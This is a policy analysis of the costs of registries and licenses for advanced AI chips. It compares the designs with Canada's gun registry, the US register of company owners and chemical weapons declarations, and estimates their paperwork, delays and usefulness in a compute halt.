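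Brookings cites two of the largest buyers on whether chips were scarce. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2025 that the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company had been short of space or power more than chips. Both companies donate to Brookings, but they would have gained the right to buy first, so they had no obvious reason to play down a shortage. Their remarks are more than a year old, and the balance between chips and power can change within months.

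Congress left the act out of the defense law it passed that December. A month later, the Commerce Department imposed a milder duty by regulation when it agreed to consider case-by-case licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required exporters to certify that the United States had a sufficient supply and that making chips for China wouldn't take factory capacity away from American users. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also couldn't exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials need reliable sales records to enforce such a limit.

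The GAIN AI Act's duty to sell to Americans first would have required public notice before a sale and let a third party take the chips. A sales register records the buyer after the sale, can stay confidential and gives nobody else a claim to the chips, so the argument about lower prices applies to it only if its records leak. Howell also quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". That is a reasonable objection to a license, but a register need not delay sales, because a chip maker can file the entry after shipping the chips.

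### Whether buyers have an alternative

In that remark, Sacks assumed that Huawei has chips to sell. In autumn 2025, CSIS said that Chinese chip makers were rapidly adding capacity and would probably soon meet domestic demand and compete with American companies abroad. More recent evidence suggests that China was still far behind a year later. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per watt.

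Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, which is equivalent to about 77,000 H100s if Colossus 2 reached the equivalent of 1.1 million in July, as Epoch AI had forecast. A country that had reached its limit of 50,000 H100s under the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted to double that number would have needed another 50,000, or about two-thirds of Horinger's computing power. Huawei could perhaps have supplied one or two such countries by making Chinese customers wait, but it could hardly have supplied dozens.

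The estimate covers one site, so it can't show how many chips Huawei makes in total or how many it could export. Huawei could win customers who want a few thousand chips even if it can't supply the largest developers. Chinese output is also growing, so sellers of registered chips may face much stronger competition by the end of a register meant to last ten years than they do now.

Switching to a less efficient chip would raise a buyer's electricity bill. A GB300 uses about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server rack, so its electricity costs about $1,700 a year at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rival chip that needed twice as much electricity for the same work would add another $1,700 a year. No buyer would pay that to avoid the $40 per chip that a compliance program costs a mid-sized cloud firm, although a much lower purchase price or a subsidy from Beijing could change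 the decision. Where the power grid limits what a site can run, the less efficient chip would also halve the site's computing capacity.

A buyer may switch suppliers for reasons other than cost. A government that fears losing access to American chips in a future dispute might pay extra for a second supplier, and a register that could support a halt would add to that fear. Low paperwork costs wouldn't change that government's mind, because it would be buying insurance against losing access.

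### What else decides where clusters go

Companies choose sites mainly for power, permits, chip supply and taxes. The table compares these factors with the cost of records and licenses for the $4 billion example cluster. The cluster's 100,000 chips would draw about 194 megawatts, not counting cooling.

| Difference between two sites | Effect on the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs one cent more per kilowatt-hour | $17 million a year |
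| A 6 percent sales tax applies to the chips | $240 million once |
| Power or a building permit comes a month after the chips | $67 million once |
| An average license review starts when the cluster is ready | $136 million once |
| A $200,000 compliance program | $0.2 million a year |
| A cluster report at 40 hours a year | about $5,000 a year |

The compliance program costs as much as raising the electricity price by about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which is too little to affect any sensible company's choice of country. But a badly timed license review can cost as much as eight years of electricity at the higher price, so it could tip the choice between two otherwise similar sites.

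Chip supply is harder to put in a table, because a country that can't get chips can't host the cluster at any price. This is a serious obstacle for a company moving abroad to escape American rules. American export controls already cover chips sent abroad, so the company might need an export license instead of a domestic one. It would also have to find a country with spare power, and the search could take longer than the review it wanted to avoid.

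These comparisons are least reliable for small expansions. A company with half-empty data centers in two countries can install its next 1,000 chips in either country within weeks. It has already paid for the buildings and power connections, so even a modest difference in paperwork or waiting time could decide where the chips go.

### What China and the EU already require

The EU already collects some of the information that an American cluster report would contain. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year who owns and operates them, where they are, how large they are, and how much electricity and water they use. Four racks of GB300s, or 288 chips, exceed that threshold. The EU threshold is therefore close to the 12 million TPP in BIS's November rule, although it applies to all data centers, whether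 or not they have AI chips.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Neither law requires operators to report chip serial numbers or get permission before building a cluster. A European operator would therefore find an American-style cluster report familiar, but an ownership register would be a new kind of work.

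China regulates AI services more closely than chips. Companies whose public generative AI services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials also review the energy use of large construction projects, including big data centers. This review is more like a license than a reporting requirement, because developers can't build until the project passes.

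Foreign reporting requirements weaken the claim that any American reporting rule would put American companies at a unique disadvantage. Such a rule would still add costs, because many of the largest companies operate in both the United States and Europe and would have to comply with both sets of rules. The United States could save them some work by accepting the EU's definitions of a site, an owner and an operator.

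### How records could help

Records can also make a country more competitive. A register would help investigators identify buyers who pass chips to smugglers supplying China. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 smuggled GB300s have about as much computing power as 25,000 H100s, or roughly a third of the estimated total at Horinger. Preventing one such shipment would slow America's main rival far more than a few weeks of paperwork would slow American companies. A register would not stop a smuggler who uses a new shell company each time, unless officials compared the records and followed up quickly.

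Better records could also replace stricter rules, as O'Gara and colleagues suggested location tests could. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore, where imported AI chips now need an American license, orders 10,000 chips a year, and each order waits in a warehouse during a license review that averages 62 days. The chips would lose about $13.6 million in value during the wait. A $200,000 record-keeping program would be worth its cost if it gave the company even a 2 percent chance of avoiding that wait.

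BIS already lets suppliers file reports instead of license applications when their customers are headquartered in the United States. According to Gayed, these reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, 2026. Foreign buyers would almost certainly also prefer reporting to waiting for a license. Extending the same terms to companies from allied countries would test this, and the number that signed up would also show how many object to sharing the information at all.

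An ownership record would also let a buyer of used chips check that the seller owns them and that nobody has reported them stolen. A bank lending against the chips could use the same record and might charge a lower interest rate, though no lender has yet offered such a discount. A reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point on a $4 billion loan would save $400,000 a year, twice the cost of the compliance program.

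### Joint adoption by several countries

If several countries adopted the same rules, a company would gain little by moving from one to another. The United States and the 18 allies on the AI Diffusion Rule's list would be a strong starting group. They include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips; South Korea, which makes much of their memory; and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country outside the group could offer cheap power and no registry or license requirements, but it would still need chips from members, who could require the same records as a condition of sale. Chinese chips would be the main way around those conditions, so joint adoption becomes less effective as Huawei's output grows.

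A common form would also save some work. A company with clusters in five countries might spend 40 hours a year on each country's report, or 200 hours in all. With a shared form, it might spend 40 hours on the first report and five on each of the others, or 60 in all. At $118 an hour, that saves only about $17,000 a year. Joint adoption is therefore worth pursuing mainly for licenses, because differences between countries' licensing rules could affect where companies build.

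The fixed list was also the AI Diffusion Rule's main diplomatic weakness, since it left out 17 EU members. A joint scheme could instead admit any country that kept the same records and accepted the same inspections. Its members would have to trust one another with commercial secrets, and the United States would have the most to disclose because it has many of the world's largest clusters. American officials might want to see allies' records but refuse to share their own. Allies would then complain again that a foreign government was watching their companies and that they had no say in how it used the information.

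## How estimates for earlier registries turned out

BIS had no chance to compare its 2024 forecasts for chip rules with real filings, but a few older registries allow some comparison. Canada's gun registry cost several times its forecast. The US Treasury raised its estimate for a register of company owners eighteenfold before anyone filed, then exempted almost every company. Declarations by American chemical plants under an arms-control treaty have stayed cheap for 25 years.

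### Canada's firearms program

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required gun owners to get licenses by January 2001 and register every gun, including ordinary rifles and shotguns, by January 2003. The government later estimated that the act covered 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns. The Department of Justice told Parliament that the program would cost C$119 million over five years and bring in C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of about C$2 million. By March 2002 the department had spent about C$688 million and kept C$59 million in fees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The auditor's follow-up, *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), gives a net cost of C$946 million by March 2005. All these cost and fee figures cover both licensing and registration.

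Total spending is a better guide to other schemes than net cost, which ended up at 473 times the forecast. Fees were expected to cover almost all of the spending, so a 10 percent overrun in spending alone would have made the net cost seven times as high as forecast. Total spending was forecast at C$119 million and came to more than C$1 billion, over eight times as much. The higher figure covers ten years instead of five, so spending per year was about four times the forecast.

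| Date of forecast | Period covered | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | Five years | C$119 million |
| May 1998 | 1995–96 to 2002–03 | C$544 million |
| February 2000 | 1995–96 to 2002–03 | C$764 million |
| May 2000 | 1995–96 to 2004–05 | Over C$1 billion |

The government had adopted the detailed regulations by May 1998. The forecast from that month still rose by 40 percent in less than two years. That is a large error, but far smaller than the error in the 1994 forecast, which was made before Parliament passed the act.

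Much of the overrun came from handling applications. The department had expected to spend C$4.60 to register a gun and C$5.50 to process a license. In 1996 it raised these figures to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun and C$23.75 for a license. It had also expected errors in 20 percent of license applications and 40 percent of registrations, but about 90 percent of both had errors or omissions, and staff had to contact the owners. This was partly because the registration form asked for details that owners didn't know and the act didn't require.

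Provincial opposition added to the cost. Five provinces refused to run the program, so the federal government had to set up its own administration there. Alberta challenged the act in court, and the case lasted until the Supreme Court upheld the act in June 2000. The auditor couldn't say how much the case cost, because the department's accounts left out some of the litigation expenses.

Changes to the rules affected the software most. Programmers built the first computer system while officials were still rewriting the forms and regulations, and by 1999 the department had issued more than 1,000 change orders. Changing one field on a form could take three to six months and cost millions of dollars. In 1998 the department expected to spend C$94.5 million on development. By 2005 the system had cost almost C$190 million, including maintenance and operation. The department then repeated the mistake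 with a replacement system. In March 2003 the contractor finished the version it had agreed to build, but Parliament was still amending the law. The replacement's expected cost rose from C$32 million to at least C$87 million, including C$30.6 million in delay costs over two years.

The registry also contained many errors, because officials had accepted incomplete forms to meet the registration deadline. From October 2004, the program checked almost 142,000 registered guns for the first time as they changed hands. It had to correct the make of 12 percent and the serial number of 3 percent. In a registry of a million chips, a 3 percent error rate would leave 30,000 serial numbers that didn't match the maker's sales records. Inspectors looking for smuggled chips would have to rule out those errors first.

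### The US register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to tell the government which people own or control them, so that criminals couldn't hide behind shell companies. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, wrote the rules. FinCEN's 2021 proposal put the first-year cost at $1.26 billion, according to a letter from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which represents small businesses within the government. The final rule put it at $22.7 billion.

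FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) explains the increase. Companies and state officials had told the bureau that its assumptions were unrealistic, and it changed several of them:

- The number of existing companies rose from 25 million to 32.6 million.
- The hourly cost of staff rose from $38.44 to $56.76.
- The time for a first report rose from 70 minutes to between 90 minutes and almost 11 hours, depending on how complicated the company's ownership was.
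- The new estimate included fees for lawyers and accountants, which the old one had left out.

Little of the change came from the larger number of companies. The average cost of a first report rose from about $45 to about $670, mainly because of the extra time and outside advice. Most companies would still have paid far less than the average. FinCEN assumed that 59 percent had a single owner and would need no adviser, and it later estimated their cost at about $82 each. A company with complicated ownership would have paid about $2,600, including roughly $2,000 for advisers.

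Keeping the register current would also have been expensive. FinCEN estimated that an owner's details had a 19 percent chance of changing in any year, mostly because people move house or companies change managers. It therefore expected 14.5 million updates a year, at a cost of $2.3 billion.

Companies had until January 1, 2025, to file. Four weeks before the deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and a second Texas judge issued another order in January. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on January 23, and the second judge suspended his own on February 18. FinCEN set a new deadline of March 21, but the Treasury announced on March 2 that it would stop enforcing the law against American companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) then exempted those companies, which reduced the number that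 still had to file a first report from 32.6 million to about 20,000, all foreign.

FinCEN estimated that about 40 percent of the first-year costs had already accrued, which would be roughly $9 billion. It based this on filings received in 2024 and its own cost estimates, not on a survey of what companies had spent. The eighteenfold increase is therefore the difference between two forecasts, and nobody knows whether the second was accurate.

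A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). But the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to restore the requirement and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

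Companies that filed on time may have paid for records that the government throws away, while those that waited for the courts saved their money. Chip owners would remember this, and if many of them put off filing, the agency would face a rush at the deadline. Canada's Department of Justice feared such a rush when only 6 percent of gun owners had applied by 1999.

### Chemical weapons declarations

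Chemical plant registration is a closer match for chip registration, because the registrants are mostly large companies with technical staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member countries to report what their industries do with chemicals that could be used in weapons. American companies send annual declarations to BIS, which also escorts the international inspectors who check the declarations.

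The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, prepared in 2025, counts about 650 declarations, reports and notices a year, which take an average of about five and a half hours each. The government spends $424,000 a year processing them, mostly to pay three employees.

Inspections cost more than paperwork. In the year BIS counted, inspectors visited 21 sites, spending two days at simpler plants and four or five at some others. The sites reported spending an average of $11,928 each, and the government spent another $24,731 per visit. The total, about $36,700, is nearly twice the cost of the data-center audit in the earlier example, partly because American officials have to accompany a foreign team. They wouldn't need to do that for a domestic chip inspection.

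BIS knows what sites spend because its rules require every inspected site to report its costs within 90 days. A chip scheme could copy this rule cheaply. BIS estimates that each inspection takes 577 hours of company work, worth about $32,600 at the hourly rate it uses. That is almost three times what the sites reported, which suggests that the estimate is too high. According to a footnote, the 577 hours come from practice inspections held before the scheme began, but according to the main text they come from industry reports.

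BIS also made a small forecast that can be compared with later filings. In 2007 it introduced a form for plants that expected to fall below the inspection threshold, and predicted in its *Supporting Statement* that the change would add 31 hours of work a year across the industry. The 2025 statement lists six of these forms and 31 hours. BIS assumed the time per form instead of measuring it, so the match shows only that BIS predicted the number of forms well.

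Preparation helped keep the scheme cheap. Before the scheme began, BIS tested the forms with nine companies and then added clearer definitions and flow charts. When BIS clarified which records inspectors could see, it asked nine plants about the extra work. Five replied, and all five already kept the records. Chip owners might also already keep serial numbers, but probably not records of every past transfer.

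Companies had worried about trade secrets, legal liability and compliance costs, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. In response, Congress exempted companies' confidential information from public records requests and set penalties for officials or inspectors who disclose it. BIS keeps the data on an isolated part of its network, and companies identify their secrets before inspectors arrive. Some secrets may still have leaked. But when BIS invited public comments on the scheme's burden in March 2025, it received none, which suggests that companies no longer consider the burden a serious problem.

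### What predicts an overrun

The table scores each scheme from 0 to 2 on five warning signs. The scores are judgments, and three past cases are too few to show which sign matters most.

- **Registrants:** 0 for up to about 1,000 firms, 1 for thousands, and 2 for hundreds of thousands of firms or people whose details someone has to check.
- **Updates:** 0 if firms file on a fixed schedule, 1 if they also file for major changes, and 2 if every sale or change of details requires a filing.
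- **Software:** 0 if ordinary files or an existing system will do, and 2 if the government needs a large new system.
- **Scope:** 0 if the rules are stable, and 2 if officials are likely to change who or what they cover.
- **Courts:** 0 if a lawsuit is unlikely, and 2 if opponents have strong reasons to sue.

| Scheme | Registrants | Updates | Software | Scope | Courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
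| Canadian firearms program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| US company-owner register | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Chemical declarations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales register | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cluster reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cluster license | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Customer identification | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Ownership register | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

A sales register scores low because a few chip makers can send files they mostly have already. Cluster reporting is nearly as simple, but officials may keep revising its threshold as chips improve. A cluster license has few applicants, but each has a lot of money at stake and good reason to sue if officials deny the license.

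Customer identification scores high because cloud firms have to check many customers. Limiting it to customers who rent hundreds of chips would lower its score for registrants from 2 to 0. The ownership register most resembles the Canadian program. It would require a filing for every transfer, as well as software to match owners' reports with makers' records. It would also affect foreign owners, who could challenge it in their own courts.

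Legal challenges, unlike the other warning signs, may not raise the total cost. The American lawsuits helped delay the deadline until a new administration dropped the requirement for domestic companies. Dropping it cut future costs but made much of the earlier spending useless.

### Where the comparison fails

There are millions of AI chips, as there are millions of guns in Canada, but the average Canadian gun owner had about three guns, while a cloud company can own 100,000 chips and list them all in one file. Chip makers also give their products machine-readable serial numbers, so few owners would have to work out which chips they have. These differences should prevent most of the errors that made Canadian applications expensive to process.

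Chips also cost far more than guns. Even if registering one chip cost ten times the C$16.28 that Canada expected to spend on an owner's first gun, that would be about 0.3 percent of the price of a $40,000 chip. A data center's owner might not notice an overrun that would anger a hunter. But high prices also make smuggling more profitable, and a truck can carry away millions of dollars' worth of chips. A chip register would therefore probably need more checking than the chemical declarations do, since chemical plants stay in one place.

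Chips also have short working lives, so most mistakes about today's chips will stop mattering in about five years, while a mistake in a gun record can last for decades. But if owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, a chip register would go out of date about as fast as FinCEN expected company owners' details to change. New chip designs would also force officials to revise definitions and thresholds, the kind of change that pushed Canada's software far over budget.

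### How much to add to an official estimate

An official estimate for a chip scheme should be multiplied by between 1 and 5, depending on the design.

| Design | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Sales register | 1 to 2 |
| Cluster reporting | 1 to 2 |
| Cluster license | 1.5 to 3 |
| Customer identification | 2 to 5 |
| Ownership register | 2 to 5 |

The bottom of the range comes from the chemical scheme, where one small forecast proved accurate and another estimate was probably too high. The figure of 2 is higher than the increase in Canada's forecast after it settled its regulations, which was 40 percent. The figure of 3 is slightly above the increase for Canada's replacement computer system, which cost 2.7 times its estimate. The top of the range is slightly above Canada's roughly fourfold increases in yearly spending and in the cost of handling an application. Canada's program is well known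 because it went so badly, so a typical registry probably does better. But the auditor's figures leave out what gun owners and dealers spent.

Most of the eighteenfold increase for the company-owner register came from costs that a careful reader could have noticed were missing from the estimate, so it isn't a reason to use a higher multiplier. Anyone using the table should first add whatever the official estimate leaves out, such as legal advice or software, and then multiply total spending, never spending minus fees.

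BIS estimates that cluster reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost 15 companies a total of $590,000 to $785,000. Doubling the higher figure gives about $1.6 million a year, or $105,000 per company. For customer identification, multiplying the more plausible estimate of $19 million by two to five gives $38 million to $95 million. BIS's high estimate of $172 million shouldn't be multiplied, because it already assumes that every telecommunications reseller would need a program.

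These multipliers apply only to paperwork, checking and administration. Waiting for a license and leaks of records need separate estimates.

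## Five designs costed on the same example

The example has three chip holders. A frontier lab has 500,000 chips spread evenly over five sites, a cloud firm has 10,000 chips at one site and 400 business customers, and a university has 1,000 chips at one site. Every chip is a GB300 that costs $40,000 and lasts five years. The lab therefore spends $4 billion a year on chips, the cloud firm $80 million and the university $8 million. All three buy from the same server manufacturer, which gets its chips from a single chip maker.

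The holders replace a fifth of their chips each year. The lab does this by refitting one whole site, so it opens a new 100,000-chip cluster every year. Cluster reporting and cluster licenses apply above 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, or 40,000 GB300s. Each of the lab's sites is well above that threshold, while the cloud firm and the university are well below it.

### The assumptions

Company staff time costs $118 an hour in the low case and $157 in the high case, the rates for managers and lawyers in BIS's cloud proposal. As in the earlier audit example, officials cost $1,000 a day, based on CBO's figures, and a site visit costs $20,000, including the host's time. Inspectors visit one site in five each year in the low case and every site in the high case. Yearly totals include a fifth of the setup cost.

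| Design | Who files | Setup hours | Hours per year | Officials' days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Chip maker | 200 to 1,000 | 120 to 480 | 12 to 120 |
| Cluster reporting | Lab | 40 to 200 | 40 to 1,000 | 10 to 40 |
| Customer identification | Cloud firm | 225 to 6,400 | 82 to 741 | 2.5 to 20 |
| Ownership register | All three holders | 700 to 7,000 | 381 to 3,540 | 19 to 192 |
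| Cluster license | Lab | 200 to 1,000 | 340 to 2,500 | 30 to 100 |

Hour figures without a named source are guesses. The chip maker files once a month. The example includes the full cost of these filings, though they would also cover every other buyer, so it overstates the sales register's cost.

For cluster reporting, 40 hours is enough to state each cluster's site, owner and chip count. BIS's 2024 proposal implied 333 hours per company if it covered 15 companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no number of its own, so the high case triples BIS's figure to 1,000 hours. That is pessimistic for a report on clusters alone, because BIS also planned to ask about AI models.

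The cloud firm gains 100 customers a year and loses as many. Checking a new customer takes 20 minutes in the low case and four hours in the high case. The yearly hours also include updating the program and certifying it. The cloud proposal in the Federal Register (2024) allows 8 to 24 hours of a manager's time and five hours of a lawyer's for each certification. The high setup figure is about $1 million, the amount a member of the i2Coalition expected a smaller company to spend.

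Existing clusters receive a license automatically, so the lab applies only for the site it refits each year. In the low case, the lab applies early enough that no chips sit idle. In the high case, the license arrives a month after the chips are ready.

### The comparison

All costs are in thousands of dollars.

| | Sales register | Cluster reporting | Customer identification | Ownership register | Cluster license |
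|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, once | 24 to 157 | 5 to 31 | 27 to 1,005 | 83 to 1,099 | 24 to 157 |
| Paperwork per year | 14 to 75 | 5 to 157 | 10 to 116 | 45 to 556 | 40 to 393 |
| Checking per year | 4 to 20 | 20 to 100 | 4 to 20 | 28 to 140 | 20 to 100 |
| Government per year | 12 to 120 | 10 to 40 | 3 to 20 | 70 to 703 | 43 to 138 |
| Delay per year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 66,667 |
| **Total per year** | **35 to 247** | **36 to 303** | **21 to 357** | **160 to 1,618** | **107 to 67,328** |
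| Exposure of secrets | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Burden on small firms | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Risk to competitiveness | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Exposure of secrets is graded low if outsiders could already work out most of the record, medium if the record adds customers, sales figures or small sites, and high if it includes future plans. The burden on small firms is low if the cloud firm and the university pay nothing, and high if either could pay more than 0.5 percent of its hardware spending. The risk to competitiveness is medium if foreign customers or owners might object, and high if the design can leave chips idle.

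The sales register, cluster reporting and customer identification cost about the same, given how wide the ranges are. The ownership register costs several times as much. A license costs less than the ownership register if no chips sit idle, but about 40 times as much if one site waits a month.

The tables below show the full arithmetic for the ownership register and the cluster license. In the ownership register's low case, holders file once for every 1,000 chips they buy or retire, or 206 times a year. In the high case, they file once for every rack of 72 chips, or 2,840 times a year. Officials must also resolve serial numbers that don't match the seller's records. The high case uses the 3 percent error rate found in Canada's gun registry, and the low case uses a tenth of that. The holders' share of the national software costs 10 cents to $1 per chip each year, compared with roughly C$2.40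 per gun for Canada's system.

| Ownership register | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 7 sites × 100 hours × $118 ÷ 5 = $16,520 | 7 × 1,000 × $157 ÷ 5 = $219,800 |
| Transfers | 206 filings × 1 hour × $118 = $24,308 | 2,840 × 1 × $157 = $445,880 |
| Yearly count of chips | 7 sites × 25 hours × $118 = $20,650 | 7 × 100 × $157 = $109,900 |
| Checking | 7 sites ÷ 5 × $20,000 = $28,000 | 7 × $20,000 = $140,000 |
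| Resolving errors | 307 chips × 0.5 hours × $125 = $19,188 | 3,066 × 0.5 × $125 = $191,625 |
| Software | 511,000 chips × $0.10 = $51,100 | 511,000 × $1 = $511,000 |
| **Total** | **$159,766** | **$1,618,205** |

Technical experts must review applications for the cluster license. They cost $1,625 a day, based on CBO's figure of $390,000 a year for the experts that a pending bill would let BIS hire.

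| Cluster license | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 200 hours × $118 ÷ 5 = $4,720 | 1,000 × $157 ÷ 5 = $31,400 |
| One application | 300 hours × $118 = $35,400 | 1,500 × $157 = $235,500 |
| Regular reports | 40 hours × $118 = $4,720 | 1,000 × $157 = $157,000 |
| Checking | 5 sites ÷ 5 × $20,000 = $20,000 | 5 × $20,000 = $100,000 |
| Expert review | 20 days × $1,625 = $32,500 | 60 × $1,625 = $97,500 |
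| Reading reports | 10 days × $1,000 = $10,000 | 40 × $1,000 = $40,000 |
| Delay | $0 | $4 billion ÷ 60 months × 1 month = $66,666,667 |
| **Total** | **$107,340** | **$67,328,067** |

### Cost as a share of hardware spend

These shares include each holder's setup, paperwork and staff time during inspections, but not the government's costs.

| Holder | Cluster reporting | Customer identification | Ownership register | Cluster license |
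|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.0003% to 0.005% | None | 0.001% to 0.018% | 0.001% to 1.7% |
| Cloud firm | None | 0.02% to 0.40% | 0.009% to 0.08% | None |
| University | None | None | 0.08% to 0.67% | None |

In the high case, the ownership register costs the university almost 40 times as large a share of its hardware spending as it costs the lab. The holders pay nothing directly for the sales register. If the chip maker passed on its costs for that register, the price of each $40,000 chip would rise by about $1.

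### Changing one assumption at a time

Costs here are in millions of dollars a year.

| Test | Sales register | Cluster reporting | Customer identification | Ownership register | Cluster license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 1.62 | 0.11 to 67 |
| Threshold 100 times lower | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.75 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 1.62 | 0.29 to 70 |
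| New site idle for three months | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 1.62 | 200 to 201 |
| Breach that year | 4.0 to 4.2 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 20 to 87 |
| That design's costs triple, except delay | 0.10 to 0.74 | 0.11 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 1.07 | 0.48 to 4.85 | 0.32 to 69 |

Lowering the threshold 100-fold, to 400 GB300s, would also cover the cloud firm and the university. Cluster reporting would cost at least twice as much, and the license would then cost more than the ownership register even if no chips sat idle. In the high case, applying for licenses and reporting on its cluster would cost the university 5.4 percent of its hardware spend, excluding the cost of any delay. The national cost would rise much more than the cost in this example, because the country has far more small clusters than frontier labs.

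The three-month test assumes that the lab applies on the day the site is ready. Applying a year ahead would avoid the cost. A three-month wait isn't extreme. Industry data cited by Transport Topics put the average wait for licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan at 76 days in the first half of 2025. In the CSIS survey, only 22 percent of exporters said their average review finished within the legal limit of 90 days. But the license would become more expensive than the ownership register after about half an hour of idle time at the new site in the low case, and about ten hours in the high case.

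The breach test assumes $2 million in damage to each organization whose chip counts, sites or customers leak, and $20 million if the lab's plans for its next site leak. Under these assumptions, the sales register costs more than cluster reporting or customer identification, because its records expose both the chip maker and the server manufacturer. At a 3 percent chance of a breach each year, the expected damage adds $600,000 a year to the license and $180,000 to the ownership register. If there is no delay, this makes the license more expensive than the ownership register in the low case, but not in the high case.

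If one design's costs triple while the others stay the same, the three cheapest designs can change order, but none of them becomes as expensive as the ownership register. If the license's costs tripled, it would cost more than the ownership register in the low case.

The cost gap between the three cheap designs and the ownership register holds in every test. The order of the cheap designs changes in at least one test, and the license's position changes when no chips sit idle.

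### What each design would deliver in a halt

The table shows how much each design would help officials find the chips, identify their operators and users, and order a stop. It assumes everyone files honestly.

| Design | Chips found | Operator found | User found | Power to order a stop | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Number sold, but not where they are | No, only the server manufacturer | No | No | $35,000 to $247,000 |
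| Cluster reporting | The lab's 500,000 | Lab | Lab, if it uses its own chips | No | $36,000 to $303,000 |
| Customer identification | None | Cloud firm | The cloud firm's 400 customers | No | $21,000 to $357,000 |
| Ownership register | All 511,000 | All three | Only owners that use their own chips | No | $160,000 to $1.6 million |
| Cluster license | The lab's 500,000 | Lab | Lab, if it uses its own chips | Yes, by suspending the license | $107,000 to $67 million |

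A separate law could order a stop under any of these designs, and the records would help officials decide whom to contact. A license itself includes that power if its terms allow suspension.

Cluster reporting costs about as much as the sales register and delivers more, since it locates 98 percent of the chips in the example. But its cost grows with the number of labs. If 25 similar labs filed reports, the yearly cost would be $0.9 million to $7.6 million, while under the sales register the chip maker would still send one file a month. The sales register also gives officials a total to compare with the labs' reports. Without such a total, they would have to take the reports on trust. Ansari notes that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent way to verify them.

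A sales register can miss smuggling that happens after the first sale. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes a March 2026 indictment that accuses three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the allegations are true, a register could have listed a server maker as the lawful first buyer of the chips and shown no sign of the later exports.

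An ownership register could reveal later sales only if owners report them. eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* describes a proposal for an audited international register of all transfers. The researchers who proposed it warned that such measures could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

Some versions of these designs cost more than an alternative without delivering more:

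- A license that officials always grant and can't suspend gives them the same information as cluster reporting, at a higher cost.
- Cluster reporting that also asks about AI models costs more than reporting on clusters alone but finds no more chips.
- Customer identification for all 400 cloud customers does little more for a halt than checking only those that rent more than 200 chips. The cloud firm has 10,000 chips, so fewer than 50 customers could rent that many at once.

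That last comparison has an important exception because, as Ansari points out, a customer can split its work among several cloud firms and rent only a little from each. Cloud firms could partly address this by tracking the total chip-hours each customer uses, but they would also have to compare totals with one another.

Cluster reporting with the lower threshold is also cheaper than the ownership register. It would find all 511,000 chips and their operators for $75,000 to $750,000 a year. Adding the sales register brings the total to between $110,000 and $1 million, still about a third less than the ownership register. For the extra money, the ownership register would let officials trace each chip by serial number through later sales. It would also cover owners with fewer than 400 chips, but the example has none.

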